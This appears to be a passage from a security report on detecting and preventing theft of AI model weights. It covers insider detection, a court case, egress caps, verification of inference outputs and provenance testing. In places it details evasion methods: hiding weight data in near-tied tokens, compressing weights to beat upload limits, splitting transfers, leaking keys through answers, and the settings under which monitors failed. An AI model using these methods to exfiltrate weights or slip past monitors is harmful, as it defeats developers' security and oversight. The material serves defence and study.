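The last row assumes that the two detectors are independent. This means that, on harmless and malicious days alike, an alert from the developer's detector does not change the chance of an alert from the provider's. The assumption matters most for harmless days, and there it often fails. If both detectors respond to large volumes, a scheduled migration will set off both. If 30 of the developer's 100 false alerts coincide with alerts from the provider's detector, precision drops from 43 percent to about 2.5 percent. If all 100 do, it falls below 0.8 percent, which is worse than using the developer's detector alone. On malicious days, the chance that both fire is between 75 and 80 percent however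 closely they are linked.

The provider's signal should therefore measure something different from the developer's. If the developer scores how much an account reads, the provider could check whether the receiving server belongs to a customer it has never dealt with. Another useful signal is a call to the account's owner, which will usually expose a masquerader because the real engineer will say she copied nothing, although a traitor can lie.

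Requiring both signals also means missing almost one theft in four, compared with one in 20 for the developer's detector alone. Since that detector raises only one alert a day, analysts can instead examine every alert and use the provider's signal to decide which ones justify waking somebody up.

### How detectors perform in published tests

Published tests give little reason to expect a detector as strong as the one assumed in the worked example. Most of these tests use the CERT Insider Threat Dataset from Carnegie Mellon University, an artificial record of sign-ins, file access, email, web use and device connections at an imaginary company. According to *Insight-LLM* (2025), release 4.2 contains about 32.8 million activities by 1,000 employees, including 7,316 malicious activities that experts planted for 70 of those employees. Release 5.2 has 2,000 employees, 99 of them malicious.

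*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) reports precision and false alerts, the two figures that matter most to a security team. Its test on release 4.2 covered 76,622 user-days, of which 966 were malicious. The highest precision for single days was 22.5 percent, from a version that used only email records. That version was less good at identifying the insiders, with an F1 score of 0.50 (F1 combines precision and detection rate into one number between 0 and 1). A comparison detector built on a general-purpose text model raised 0.42 false alerts a day, mainly because it found almost nothing. Its F1 score for identifying insiders was 0.03, and the full framework's score was about 22 times higher.

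The email version's precision was 22.5 percent, against 0.9 percent in the worked example, because attacks were much more common in the test, where one user-day in 79 was malicious. The email version was about 23 times as likely to flag a malicious day as a harmless one. If that ratio stayed the same but only one day in 100,000 were malicious, its precision would be about 0.02 percent. The detector in the worked example is better at telling malicious days from harmless ones, with a ratio of 950, roughly 40 times as high. The rates also differ for single actions, with about one malicious activity in 4,500 in release 4.2 and one in 5 million in the example.

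Even this dataset has few malicious examples for training. *Insider Threat Detection Using GCN and Bi-LSTM* (2025), which combines a graph of user activity with a sequence model, used 84 malicious sequences and 146,721 normal ones from release 5.2. *MambaITD* (2025) makes up for the shortage by generating artificial malicious examples that resemble the existing ones. These help a detector learn but also cause it to overestimate how common attacks are, so a team has to reset the threshold before live use.

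How researchers split the data also affects how well a result carries over to real use. *Insight-LLM* and *RMSL* (2025) train on the first year and test on the following six months, as a company would have to. *RMSL* also learns only from labels on whole sessions but has to identify individual malicious actions, which is realistic because investigators often know that a session was malicious before they know which step did the damage. *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (2026) trains on each malicious user's normal behaviour from both before and after the attack. A live detector has no data from after the attack, so this design suits studying past cases better than daily monitoring.

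The main objection to all these results is that synthetic data makes detectors look better than they are. Software that generates ordinary behaviour from a limited set of patterns leaves out much of the irregularity of real work, so a planted attack stands out. *Chimera* criticises the lack of realism in the simulated users. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) lists specific gaps: the CERT data contain no anomalies in sign-in systems, no social engineering, and no trail of somebody gathering data in stages before removing it. A thief would probably take weights in this last way. *OrgForge-IT* promotes its own synthetic dataset as a replacement, but the gaps it names are easy to check. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* describes CERT as a real enterprise dataset and treats the test as evidence that its method generalises. Because the data are synthetic, the test cannot show how well the method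 would work on a real company's logs.

Researchers keep using CERT because companies rarely release logs of real insider attacks. A developer can get better evidence from its own systems. It can measure the false-positive rate on live logs, since nearly everything in them is harmless. To measure the detection rate, it can ask trusted staff to stage thefts of a dummy checkpoint without warning the analysts. If the analysts catch all 20 staged thefts, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the detection rate for thefts of that type is at least 86 percent. Real thieves may be more inventive than the staff who imitate them, so this figure is probably too high for real thefts.

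### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding's case shows in unusual detail how an insider can evade a company's extensive monitoring. He took trade secrets rather than model weights. The files described Google's AI chips, the machines and network cards around them, and the software that coordinates thousands of chips to train and run large models. Ding had legitimate access to the files because he had joined Google in 2019 to work on that software.

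According to the indictment, he began uploading confidential material to a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued at intervals until 2 May 2023. He copied text from the source files into Apple Notes on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them from Google's own network. The prosecutors wrote that this helped him evade immediate detection. A system that identifies confidential files by name or hash would not have matched the PDFs to the source files, and an upload to Google Cloud may not look unusual at Google.

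The indictment puts the total at more than 1,000 files. At trial, prosecutors cited more than 500, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, while the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* puts the amount at over 2,000 pages. During the same period, Ding was founding one Chinese company and discussing a job as chief technology officer of another, without telling Google about either.

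Google noticed him after he uploaded more files to a second personal account on 2 December 2023, while in China. Six days later he told a Google investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work and had no intention of leaving Google. He signed a statement that he had destroyed all copies, without mentioning the earlier uploads. On 14 December he booked a one-way flight to Beijing, and on 26 December he resigned.

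On 29 December Google learned that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing the month before as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up. It suspended his access, searched his network history and found the uploads, 19 months after the first of them. The evidence had been in the logs all along, but information from outside the company prompted the search. Camera footage then showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at his US office on three days in December when he was in China. The Impossible Location Signal should catch a badge scan in one country and a sign-in from another, but the indictment's account of how Google exposed him includes no such alert.

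Google could have searched his full history on 8 December, when it already knew that he had sent company files to a private account. The Justice Department says he downloaded the stolen trade secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning, so he did this after signing the statement. A search on 8 December might have prevented the download. The search would also have needed old records, because 90 days of logs would have included nothing from the first year of uploads.

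Stealing weights by Ding's method would be much harder. His 2,000 pages would probably fit into 100 megabytes, while a terabyte of weights is 10,000 times as large and can't be pasted into a notes program. RAND notes that the size of frontier models makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor. The case is therefore weak evidence about how visible a weight theft would be, though it is better evidence that a company can log an insider's actions for a year without anyone connecting them.

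A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. It deliberated for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts but let the trade-secret convictions stand. He found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

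On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months and that the judge thought it too low for what Ding had done. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him, Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

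### Automated accounts and AI agents

Programs read weights far more often than people do. Machines that serve customers load the model when they start, training jobs save and reload checkpoints, and test jobs open each new version. These programs use service accounts, which are assigned to a task instead of a person. A night-time read by a service account is no sign of misuse, and the amount the account reads can jump a hundredfold when many machines restart after a fault.

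A service account's work is often regular enough for the developer to predict exactly. If 50 machines start and each loads one copy of a 1-terabyte model, the storage log should show 50 terabytes of reads. A fifty-first terabyte needs an explanation, such as a machine repeating a failed load. Fixed rules also work well. An account that serves one model should not need to open an old checkpoint of another, and nobody should be typing commands under its name. Service accounts are valuable to attackers because they have wide permissions and no owner who might notice something odd, so a developer should apply these checks before trying anything more elaborate.

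AI agents, which carry out tasks by choosing and running their own commands, are harder to monitor. An agent may compare checkpoints in the morning and reorganise storage in the afternoon, so its past activity is a poor guide to what it should do next. If it works under an engineer's account, its thousands of actions also obscure the engineer's usual pattern of activity, making it harder to detect someone else using the account. Each agent run therefore needs its own identity, a record of who started it and why, and permissions that expire when the task ends. The detector can then check the agent's actions against the task.

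Agents also make the base-rate problem worse. If 200 agents each make 5,000 accesses a day, a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent produces 1,000 false alerts a day, 20 times as many as the 1,000 accounts in the worked example produced. Scoring whole tasks instead of individual accesses helps, as scoring whole days did. If each agent does ten tasks a day, the same rate produces two false alerts a day.

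Copies of the same agent doing similar work can be compared with one another, but they can all change at once. A new version of the underlying model may alter how every copy works, and a malicious instruction in a document they all read may mislead every copy in the same way. No copy then stands out from the rest, so the developer should also compare the group's behaviour with how it behaved before the change. The CERT data simulate an office in 2010 and 2011 and contain no AI agents, so the tests based on them don't show how well these comparisons work for agents.

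## Watching outbound traffic for the weights

A thief whose access looks like ordinary work still has to get the files out. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* points out that weights can leave a data centre only on a physical device or through its internet connection. If the building is secure, the developer can concentrate on the network. The size of the weights helps the developer there, because a terabyte can take days to send, compared with a tiny fraction of a second for a password.

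### How long copying takes

The time a thief needs follows from a simple formula:

time = size ÷ (compression factor × unnoticed rate)

The compression factor is how many times smaller the thief makes the weights before sending them. The unnoticed rate is how fast the thief can send data without anyone reacting. An uncompressed 1-terabyte model takes 11.6 days to send at 1 megabyte per second, and under three hours at 100 megabytes per second.

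The rate is the total across every machine the thief controls. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* gives the example of 10,000 servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights. If the weights take up a terabyte, each server would leak 100 megabytes, which it could send in 100 seconds at 1 megabyte per second. No single server would look very unusual, so the developer has to add up the traffic from all of them.

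Monitoring also has to add up traffic over time. MITRE ATT&CK's *Data Transfer Size Limits*, an entry in a public catalogue of intruders' techniques, describes how a group called LuminousMoth split its stolen archives into parts to get around a 5-megabyte limit. As with reads of the weight store, a daily total for each destination catches split transfers that a rule about single transfers misses.

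### Limiting egress

In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt proposed that developers cap the total data that can leave their inference servers, the machines that run the model for customers. Because the weights are so large, a low enough cap would prevent an intruder from getting them out in any useful time, even with complete control of those servers. The cap therefore has to be enforced by separate network equipment that the servers' administrators cannot reconfigure.

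A cap mostly gives other defences more time to work, and if nobody is looking for the intruder, it only delays the theft. Suppose a security team has a 10 percent chance each day of discovering an intruder by any means. A thief who needs 11.6 days then has about a 30 percent chance (0.9^11.6) of finishing undiscovered. At 100 megabytes per second the chance is 99 percent, and at 0.1 megabytes per second it is about one in 200,000.

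Anthropic introduced egress bandwidth controls in May 2025 based on the same reasoning. The company expected to tighten them until a thief would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being detected, even from badly compromised systems.

Limiting outbound traffic is difficult because a server with many users has to send a lot of data anyway. One participant in the discussion of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* thinks it reasonably likely that a developer's normal outflow is on a similar scale to the weights of its best model. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) assume that an average user generates ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. With 100 million users, that comes to 3 terabytes a day. A thief who could use all of that traffic would copy a 1-terabyte model in eight hours. Customers would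 notice if their answers stopped arriving, so the thief could use only part of it, but a cap set just above normal traffic is clearly not enough protection.

The developer can reduce the allowance without turning customers away by compressing answers before they leave. It can also separate the machines that hold the language model from those that produce images, speech and video, and limit the traffic between them. The language model's servers then need to send only text. Brown and colleagues estimate that one image a day raises a user's traffic from 30 kilobytes to 1.5 megabytes, and that half an hour each of speech and video raises it to more than a gigabyte.

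A cap works best on systems that don't serve customers, such as an archive of old checkpoints or a training cluster. In the invented case of the contractor's engineer, the terabyte left a new storage area in the developer's cloud account. If the transfer took five days, it ran at about 2.3 megabytes per second. A storage area for checkpoints has little reason to send anything to a rented server, so the developer could have blocked that traffic altogether.

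### What compression does to a limit

Brown and colleagues found that a thief can compress weights much further than engineers do for everyday use, because the thief can repair the damage with additional training after the theft. They shrank a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2 from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, roughly a fourteenth of its size, which they describe as 16-fold compression. After compression and repair, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing earns about 25 percent, fell from 56.5 percent to 54.9 percent.

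The paper's higher compression figures, up to 100-fold, have less support. At about 28-fold compression, the same model's score dropped to 48.4 percent. A larger, 7-billion-parameter version fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent at only about 10-fold compression, although Brown and colleagues gave it a twentieth as much repair training. They also suggest that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model might shrink 160-fold, but they based that estimate on how closely the compressed numbers match the originals and did not test whether the model still worked.

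Sixteen-fold compression is therefore a sensible planning assumption. The evidence for it comes from one small model, but a determined thief could spend far more on repairing the compressed model than the researchers did. The table gives the copying time for a 1-terabyte model.

| Unnoticed rate | Uncompressed | 16-fold | 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kilobytes per second | 3.2 years | 72 days | 11.6 days |
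| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days | 17 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 100 megabytes per second | 2.8 hours | 10 minutes | 1.7 minutes |

A developer can rearrange the formula to set a limit on outbound traffic. To make the theft of a 1-terabyte model take at least 30 days, it could allow 386 kilobytes per second if thieves did not compress the weights. If they could compress them 16-fold, it could allow only 24 kilobytes per second, which is enough text for about 70,000 users at ten pages a day each. That limit would suit a model restricted to a company's own researchers but not a popular public service.

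Brown and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a thief who has to hide the data in answers to customers. They assume a 3.6-terabyte model, 200,000 accounts under the thief's control and hidden data in a tenth of the output. With text alone, copying the model would take about 16 years, or six months with 32-fold compression. If each account also receives an image a day, compression cuts the time from about four months to four days, the kind of change behind the paper's claim that compression cuts a theft from months to days. However, 32-fold is more compression than any model they tested withstood without a clear loss of quality.

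The estimate leaves out two things that would help the defender. More activity by the thief should raise the chance of detection, and compressing a huge model uses computing power on the compromised servers. Unexplained processor load on a machine that holds weights is therefore worth an alert.

The paper also compares three changes to the weights themselves. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress, so a ten-day theft would take 11 days at most. A second defence regularly transforms the weights so that pieces stolen at different times do not fit together. The researchers found an easy way to undo this for a single layer, but recovering a whole model that way was much harder. They preferred the third, a forensic watermark, which helps an owner recognise a stolen copy afterwards but does not slow the copying. They call upload limits one of the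 most straightforward and effective defences, and their calculations already assume that the developer has them.

### Data hidden in ordinary answers

Once a developer caps outbound traffic and blocks unknown destinations, data can leave an inference server mainly through its answers to customers. An intruder who controls the server can encode pieces of the weights in the wording of those answers, and an accomplice with a customer account can collect them. This is a form of steganography, the hiding of data in innocent-looking material.

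One simple filter searches the model's answers for long strings of numbers, and another uses a second language model to measure how surprising the text is. An attacker can get past both by encoding the weights in natural sentences.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* instead uses the fact that the developer can work out what the server should have sent. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It gives every possible token a score, and the server then makes a random choice weighted by those scores. The randomness comes from a seed, a starting number from which a program generates all the others. In one common method, the server picks the token i with the highest value of

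ℓᵢ / T + gᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the model's score for the token, T is a setting for how varied the answers should be, and gᵢ is a random number derived from the seed. Anyone who has the same model, prompt, settings and seed can repeat the calculation and should get the same token.

The match is not quite perfect because computers round numbers. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the result, and the order depends on the type of chip and how busy the server is. These differences matter only when the two leading tokens are almost tied. If their totals are 7.31 and 7.30, an error of 0.02 can change which one leads, but it could not if the totals were 7.31 and 5.10. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found in *DiFR* that more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly, and that when a token did not match, there were usually only two or three candidates.

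The attacker can hide data only in this small remainder, since any other change would disagree with the recomputed answer.

### The detector and its results

In the proposed system, the gateway between the inference servers and the customers logs every prompt, answer and seed. A separate verification server recomputes a random sample of the answers. It feeds in the answer that was sent and checks each token given the ones before it, so one mismatch does not affect the checks on later tokens.

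The verifier estimates how likely rounding errors alone were to have produced each token. If the likelihood is above a threshold, it classes the token as safe. Otherwise it checks the token's rank in the model's scores before the random numbers were added. With a cutoff of eight, a token near the top of the ranking is suspicious and one further down is dangerous.

This classification also limits how much an attacker could leak, whatever code they use. A choice among n acceptable tokens can carry log₂ n bits of hidden information, so a position with one acceptable token carries none and a position with two carries one bit. A suspicious token can therefore carry at most 3 bits, while a dangerous one could be anything in the vocabulary and carry about 16. Adding up the limits for each position gives the maximum for the whole answer.

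*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* tests this on four openly available models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 30 billion parameters. The tests used 500 prompts from a collection of real chats, with answers of up to 500 tokens. On the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the detector limited the leaked data to less than 0.5 percent of what the answers could otherwise have carried, which would slow a theft at least 200-fold. The paper estimates that stealing a 1-terabyte model through 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day would take over 200 days instead of about one.

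For this result, the paper gives two different false-positive rates, meaning the share of legitimate tokens that the detector flags as dangerous. The abstract puts the rate below 10⁻², or 1 percent, and the introduction puts it at 10⁻² percent, a hundred times lower. At 1 percent, a 500-token answer would contain five false positives on average. At the lower rate, there would be about one in every 20 answers. Because real attacks are so rare, even the lower rate would produce more false alarms than a security team could review at a service that sends millions of answers a day.

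The 200-day estimate leaves out compression, and compressing the weights 16-fold would reduce it to 12.5 days. But the estimate is also based on the thief collecting every answer the service sends. If accomplices hold only 0.2 percent of the accounts, as Brown and colleagues assume, stealing the compressed weights would take about 17 years. The developer's checks on who opens accounts, and how many they open, may therefore matter as much as the detector.

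Keeping the seed secret from the accomplice would lower the limit further. If a share p of positions has q acceptable tokens and the rest have one, an answer carries roughly p × log₂ q bits per token. With the paper's values of 2 percent and two tokens, that is 0.02 bits. This lower limit holds only if the random numbers depend on the tokens already chosen and the server doesn't have time to search through many possible answers. According to the paper, an attacker might also find prompts with more near-ties than usual.

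### Deciding when to raise an alarm

The method in the 2025 paper scores single tokens and leaves each developer to decide how many suspicious ones justify an alarm. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested the simplest rule, an alarm at the first dangerous token, on sequences of 250 answers. Warr, who works at Anthropic, is an author of both papers. The alarm went off for 98 to 100 percent of the honest sequences. It also missed every attack by an intruder who did not know the seed, because the altered tokens all ranked high enough to count as suspicious rather than dangerous.

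Their alternative gathers evidence across answers. The monitor first measures how often honest answers contain a mismatch that is too wide to be a near-tie. It sets a cautious upper estimate q for that frequency and starts with an evidence score of 1. After each answer it multiplies the score by

1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it does not. The monitor chooses the weight λ from earlier answers only. If q is 0.05 and λ is 10, an answer with a wide mismatch multiplies the score by 10.5 and an answer without one halves it. The full method averages seven of these scores, each with a different definition of "wide", and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200.

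The score is not expected to grow on honest traffic. Ville's inequality, a result in probability theory, therefore limits the chance that it ever reaches 200 to 1 in 200, however long the monitoring continues. Allowing another 0.5 percent for the risk that q is too low gives a total false-alarm risk of 1 percent for the whole monitoring period. A per-token false-positive rate does not limit the total risk, because false alarms accumulate as monitoring continues.

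In tests on four models, the new monitor raised no false alarms and caught every attack by an intruder who didn't know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers. An intruder who knows the seed can alter tokens only where rounding errors would be a believable explanation. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor caught this attacker in every sequence at 0.026 bits per token, usually after about 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model behind the earlier paper's main result, it caught none of the attacker's sequences at rates up to 0.030 bits per token. Mismatches are more common in that model's honest traffic, which makes the attacker's changes harder to detect.

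These sequences came from reshuffling 250 answers per setting, so they provide little evidence of how results would vary between real services. The 1 percent guarantee holds only while the prompts, hardware and software resemble those used for calibration, so the developer has to recalibrate after updating the serving software. If an intruder is already altering answers during calibration, the monitor will treat the leak as normal.

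At 0.03 bits per token, copying a terabyte would take an enormous number of answers, but a 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 17 answers of 500 tokens. The size of the weights offers no protection against a thief who already has an encrypted backup and needs only the key. This is another reason to keep master keys inside the key service.

Both attacks also relied on the API returning the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens, which helped the accomplice decode the message. Anthropic's API does not return them. Withholding them blocks these attacks, although an attacker could still design a slower one that uses only the text.

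### What the verifier depends on

Recomputing answers only helps if the intruder has not also taken over the verification server. This server can be slow, so it can run simpler code on separate hardware with its own administrators. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* suggests running several verification servers, each under an independent team, and limiting what each can send to little more than its verdicts. But each server holds another copy of the weights, which the developer has to add to its inventory and protect.

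The log must contain the answers as customers received them. An intruder who can send one answer and log another will pass every check, so the gateway should do the logging, not the inference server. The verifier must also choose which answers to check in a way the intruder can't predict.

The seed needs protection too, because someone who can pick it can send a message through the choice of random numbers while every token still matches. The paper's main threat model allows outside attackers to control the seed, but its appendix on trust assumptions rules that out. Following the appendix is safer and would mean not letting customers set seeds.

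The extra computing needed for recomputation looks manageable. A model can check a finished answer faster than it can write one because it processes all the tokens together. Karvonen and colleagues put the speedup at three to five times, so checking every answer would increase computing use by roughly 20 to 33 percent, and checking one in a hundred would increase it by about 0.3 percent at most.

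Checking a small sample of answers should be enough to detect bulk theft. Even at 16 bits per token, a 500-token answer carries only a kilobyte, so sending out a terabyte of weights compressed 16-fold would take more than 60 million answers. A check of one answer in 100,000 would include about 600 of them. Sampling is much less useful for detecting a stolen key. If sending out the key takes 17 answers and the developer checks 1 percent of all answers, it has only a 16 percent chance of checking any of the 17.

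It is less certain that the method would work on a large commercial service. The tests used text from fairly small models, and the detector did slightly worse on the longest prompts, which were 12,000 tokens. The researchers did not test speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject. Some versions accept any sufficiently likely draft, which would leave more room for hidden data. A developer could remove most of the rounding differences and compare answers exactly by using the same hardware and special software throughout, but large services often mix several types of chip.

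A software fault can also set off an alarm, because it can produce the same mismatches as an attack. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at Anthropic that degraded answers for weeks before anyone found it. Catching such faults gives a developer a second reason to run the checks, but it also means investigators should look for a fault as well as an intruder. While they investigate, the developer can send a recomputed answer in place of a doubtful one, or slow down the accounts and machines involved.

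### Routes that avoid the answers

None of this helps if the weights leave some other way. A developer with valid credentials can copy a checkpoint from a build machine to outside storage, and a thief can take a backup from a less secure site. Flaws in cloud platforms can also expose weights. Unit 42's *ModeLeak* describes how an attacker could steal a customer's other models once the customer deployed a poisoned one on Google's Vertex AI.

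| Route | Effect of an egress limit | Effect of recomputing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Data hidden in customers' answers | Slows it, but must allow normal traffic | Limits the leak and may reveal it |
| Direct upload from an inference server | Slows it | None |
| Copy from a developer's or training machine | Slows it only if the limit covers that network | None |
| Copy from a backup | Slows it only if the limit covers the backup site | None |
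| Drive carried out of the building | None | None |
| Signals in the timing of answers | Little, because they add no data | None |

A further rule can deal with direct uploads by letting a message out through the gateway only if it answers an incoming request, so an intruder cannot simply open a connection and start sending. Sending answers at a steady pace makes it harder for an intruder to send signals through timing. The access logs and detectors described in earlier sections remain the main defence for developers' machines and backups. Against drive theft, the developer depends on encryption and physical security.

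### What a cloud provider or auditor could run

A cloud provider is well placed to enforce an egress limit, because it controls the edge of the network and does not need to read the traffic to do so. The developer would have to tell the provider which machines and storage areas hold weights, where they may send data, and how much they normally send. The provider could then keep running totals and warn the developer when one approaches the limit. The developer should still keep its own count of outbound data at its gateway, in case the intruder is inside the provider.

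Recomputing answers requires much more trust, because whoever does it needs the weights, the exact version of the serving software, the settings, the seeds, and customers' prompts and answers. A provider could supply isolated machines with confidential computing for this work, and the developer could control the software and receive the results.

An outside auditor can test both defences without taking a copy of the weights. For the egress limit, the auditor would need a complete list of network connections, the limit on each, the record of changes and the daily totals. The list has to be complete because the weights could leave through a single forgotten connection that has no limit. The auditor could then try to send a large dummy file from a machine that holds weights and see where it stops.

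To test the verifier, the auditor could have a few staff alter some answers on a test server without telling the security team, then count how many the verifier flags. Checking only answers sent to the auditor's own account would provide weaker evidence, because a compromised server could send unaltered answers to that account while leaking the weights to others. The auditor should also confirm that the verifier samples from all traffic.

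For openly released models, customers can do some of the checks themselves. Karvonen and colleagues compared answers from several companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B with their own calculations, with random sampling turned off. For a closed model, a provider might instead offer fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. These fingerprints can show that an answer is consistent with the model, but a dishonest server could produce any text and compute a matching fingerprint afterwards.

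Cryptographic proofs could in principle let an outsider verify a calculation without seeing the weights. One system that Karvonen and colleagues cite needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model, so proving a 500-token answer would take about 15 days.

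## Recognising stolen weights on other people's machines

A developer that misses a theft may still find the copy later, because a thief who wants to use the weights has to run them somewhere. In the invented case of the contractor's engineer, the terabyte ended up on a rented server. Only the company that rents out the server can look inside it, within limits, and that company does not know what the developer's weights look like. Finding the copy therefore takes one organisation that can describe the weights and another that can see the machine, or at least somebody who can send prompts to the model running on it.

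### Matching the files

The simplest check compares file hashes. Two different files are so unlikely to share a 256-bit hash that a match practically proves the files are identical. Whoever runs the check has to read the suspect file, but the developer only has to supply the hash. However, changing a single number changes the hash, as does splitting the same weights into pieces of a different size. Hashing each layer separately avoids the splitting problem but still fails after fine-tuning (further training) or compression. File hashes are therefore most useful soon after a theft, before the thief has altered anything.

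A weight fingerprint is a measurement computed from a model's weights that should change little when somebody modifies the model. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) lists four modifications that a fingerprint should survive: fine-tuning, quantisation (storing each number in fewer bits), pruning (deleting parts of the model) and merging with another model. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) uses the standard deviation of the numbers in each parameter matrix, a table of weights in one of the model's layers. *SELF* (2025) uses singular values and eigenvalues, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions.

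*SELF* measured the distance between the fingerprints of Llama 2 7B and six fine-tuned versions of it. All six distances were below 13, low enough for the method to identify the models as relatives, while two older measures missed some of them. The method also recognised pruned versions. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), a newer fingerprint's similarity score stayed close to 1, a perfect match, for every fine-tuned model tested, while scores from the same two older measures dropped clearly for some.

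All these methods need the suspect's weights. They produce a similarity score rather than a probability, so the developer has to test many unrelated models to find out how often they score as high. If none of 300 unrelated models crosses the threshold, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the false-match rate is below about 1 percent. A match would then be enough to justify an investigation, but it would only weakly support an accusation.

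### Marking each copy

A watermark is a hidden label that the developer writes into the weights. If every copy has a different label, investigators can tell from a recovered file which copy leaked and which storage logs to search.

Brown and colleagues tested such a watermark alongside their compression experiments. They wrote a 128-bit label, giving the time and place of the copy, into one layer by slightly changing randomly chosen weights. An error-correcting code lets the developer read the label even if some bits have changed. Marking the layer took a tenth of a second. After fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3 percent of the raw bits were wrong, and the decoder recovered the whole label.

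To read the label, the developer needs the suspect model's weights and a secret record of which weights it changed. An unrelated model would yield more or less random bits, which would match a given 128-bit label about once in 3 × 10³⁸ tries. Error correction raises that chance, but it remains negligible.

It is less clear that the label would survive a real theft. The experiment did not test deliberate removal or the 16-fold compression described in the same paper. The repair training after that compression used a billion tokens, more than 800 times as many as the watermark test. Still, marking takes little enough effort to be worth doing. The inventory should record which label each copy carries, and the verification server that recomputes answers should use the same marked copy as the server it checks.

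### Questioning a suspect model

If the suspect model is behind an API, the developer can only send it prompts and study the answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, sent the same short random prompts to a suspect model, its possible parent and a set of unrelated control models. They counted how often the first token of the answers agreed, and then tested whether the suspect agreed with the parent significantly more often than with any control. For agreement rates μ (with the parent) and μᵢ (with a control) over T prompts, the usual test statistic is

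z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2m(1 − m) / T)

where m is the average of the two rates. Suppose a suspect agrees with the developer's model on 40 percent of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 34 percent. Then z is 4.8, and luck in the choice of prompts would produce such a gap less than once in a million tries.

The researchers ran the test on more than 600 public models with up to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, it found 80 to 90 percent of the derived models, and 90 to 95 percent of its identifications were correct. Close to 100 percent were correct when the researchers named the suspected parent in advance, as a developer looking for its own model would. The derived models were fine-tuned or otherwise customised versions of their parents, so these figures reflect ordinary modification, but the paper gives no separate result for compression.

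The one-in-a-million figure accounts only for luck in the choice of prompts, not for the possibility that two unrelated models are alike, for instance because their developers used similar training data. The most similar pair of pre-trained models gave the same first token on 64 percent of random prompts. Choosing prompts on which models tend to disagree reduced this to 16 percent and cut the number of prompts needed from 3,000 to 500. The choice of controls matters even more. With only four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55 percent on one benchmark and below 10 percent on the other. A frontier developer may struggle to find enough comparable models to use as controls.

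*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) presents a test that needs no controls because it uses the order of the training data. Developers shuffle their training examples, and later examples leave a stronger trace in the finished model than earlier ones. The test checks whether the suspect's behaviour, or even text the suspect has published, correlates with that order. A model with no connection to the training run should show no correlation beyond chance, so the test gives a proper false-positive probability. It works only if the developer kept a record of the order.

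A distilled imitation could also pass either test, so neither result proves that somebody copied the weights.

### Secret questions, and one identification worked through

Planted questions separate theft from distillation better. *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (Russinovich, Cai and Salem, 2024) describes how a developer can train a model to give set answers to ten secret questions. The developer picks each answer from 256 candidates by hashing the question together with the full lists of questions and candidates, and can therefore show that it did not invent the pairs after seeing the suspect's replies. A company that distils the model is unlikely to ask those ten questions by accident.

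To test a suspect, the developer asks each question once and counts a match if the reply begins with the set answer. Russinovich and colleagues require two matches. They found that unmarked models gave the set answer less than once in 1,000 attempts. With p = 0.001, the probability that an unrelated model reaches at least two matches is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ − 10p(1 − p)⁹ ≈ 0.0000448

or about one in 22,000. A marked model that still gives each set answer 90 percent of the time passes in more than 99.99 percent of tests.

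Whether a false-match rate of one in 22,000 is low enough depends on how many models the developer tests. Across 1,000 unrelated services, the chance of at least one false match is about 4 percent. Across 100,000, the developer should expect four or five false matches. Requiring three matches lowers the chance of a false match to about one in 8 million per service but misses more altered copies. If fine-tuning has reduced the chance of each set answer to 30 percent, a copy passes the two-match test 85 percent of the time and the three-match test 62 percent.

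The result also depends heavily on p. The candidate answers include common openings such as "Sure" and "Absolutely", and some models begin many of their replies that way. If p were 1 percent, the false-match probability would rise to about one in 230. The developer should therefore also ask the suspect model some ordinary questions, to see how often it gives the set answers anyway.

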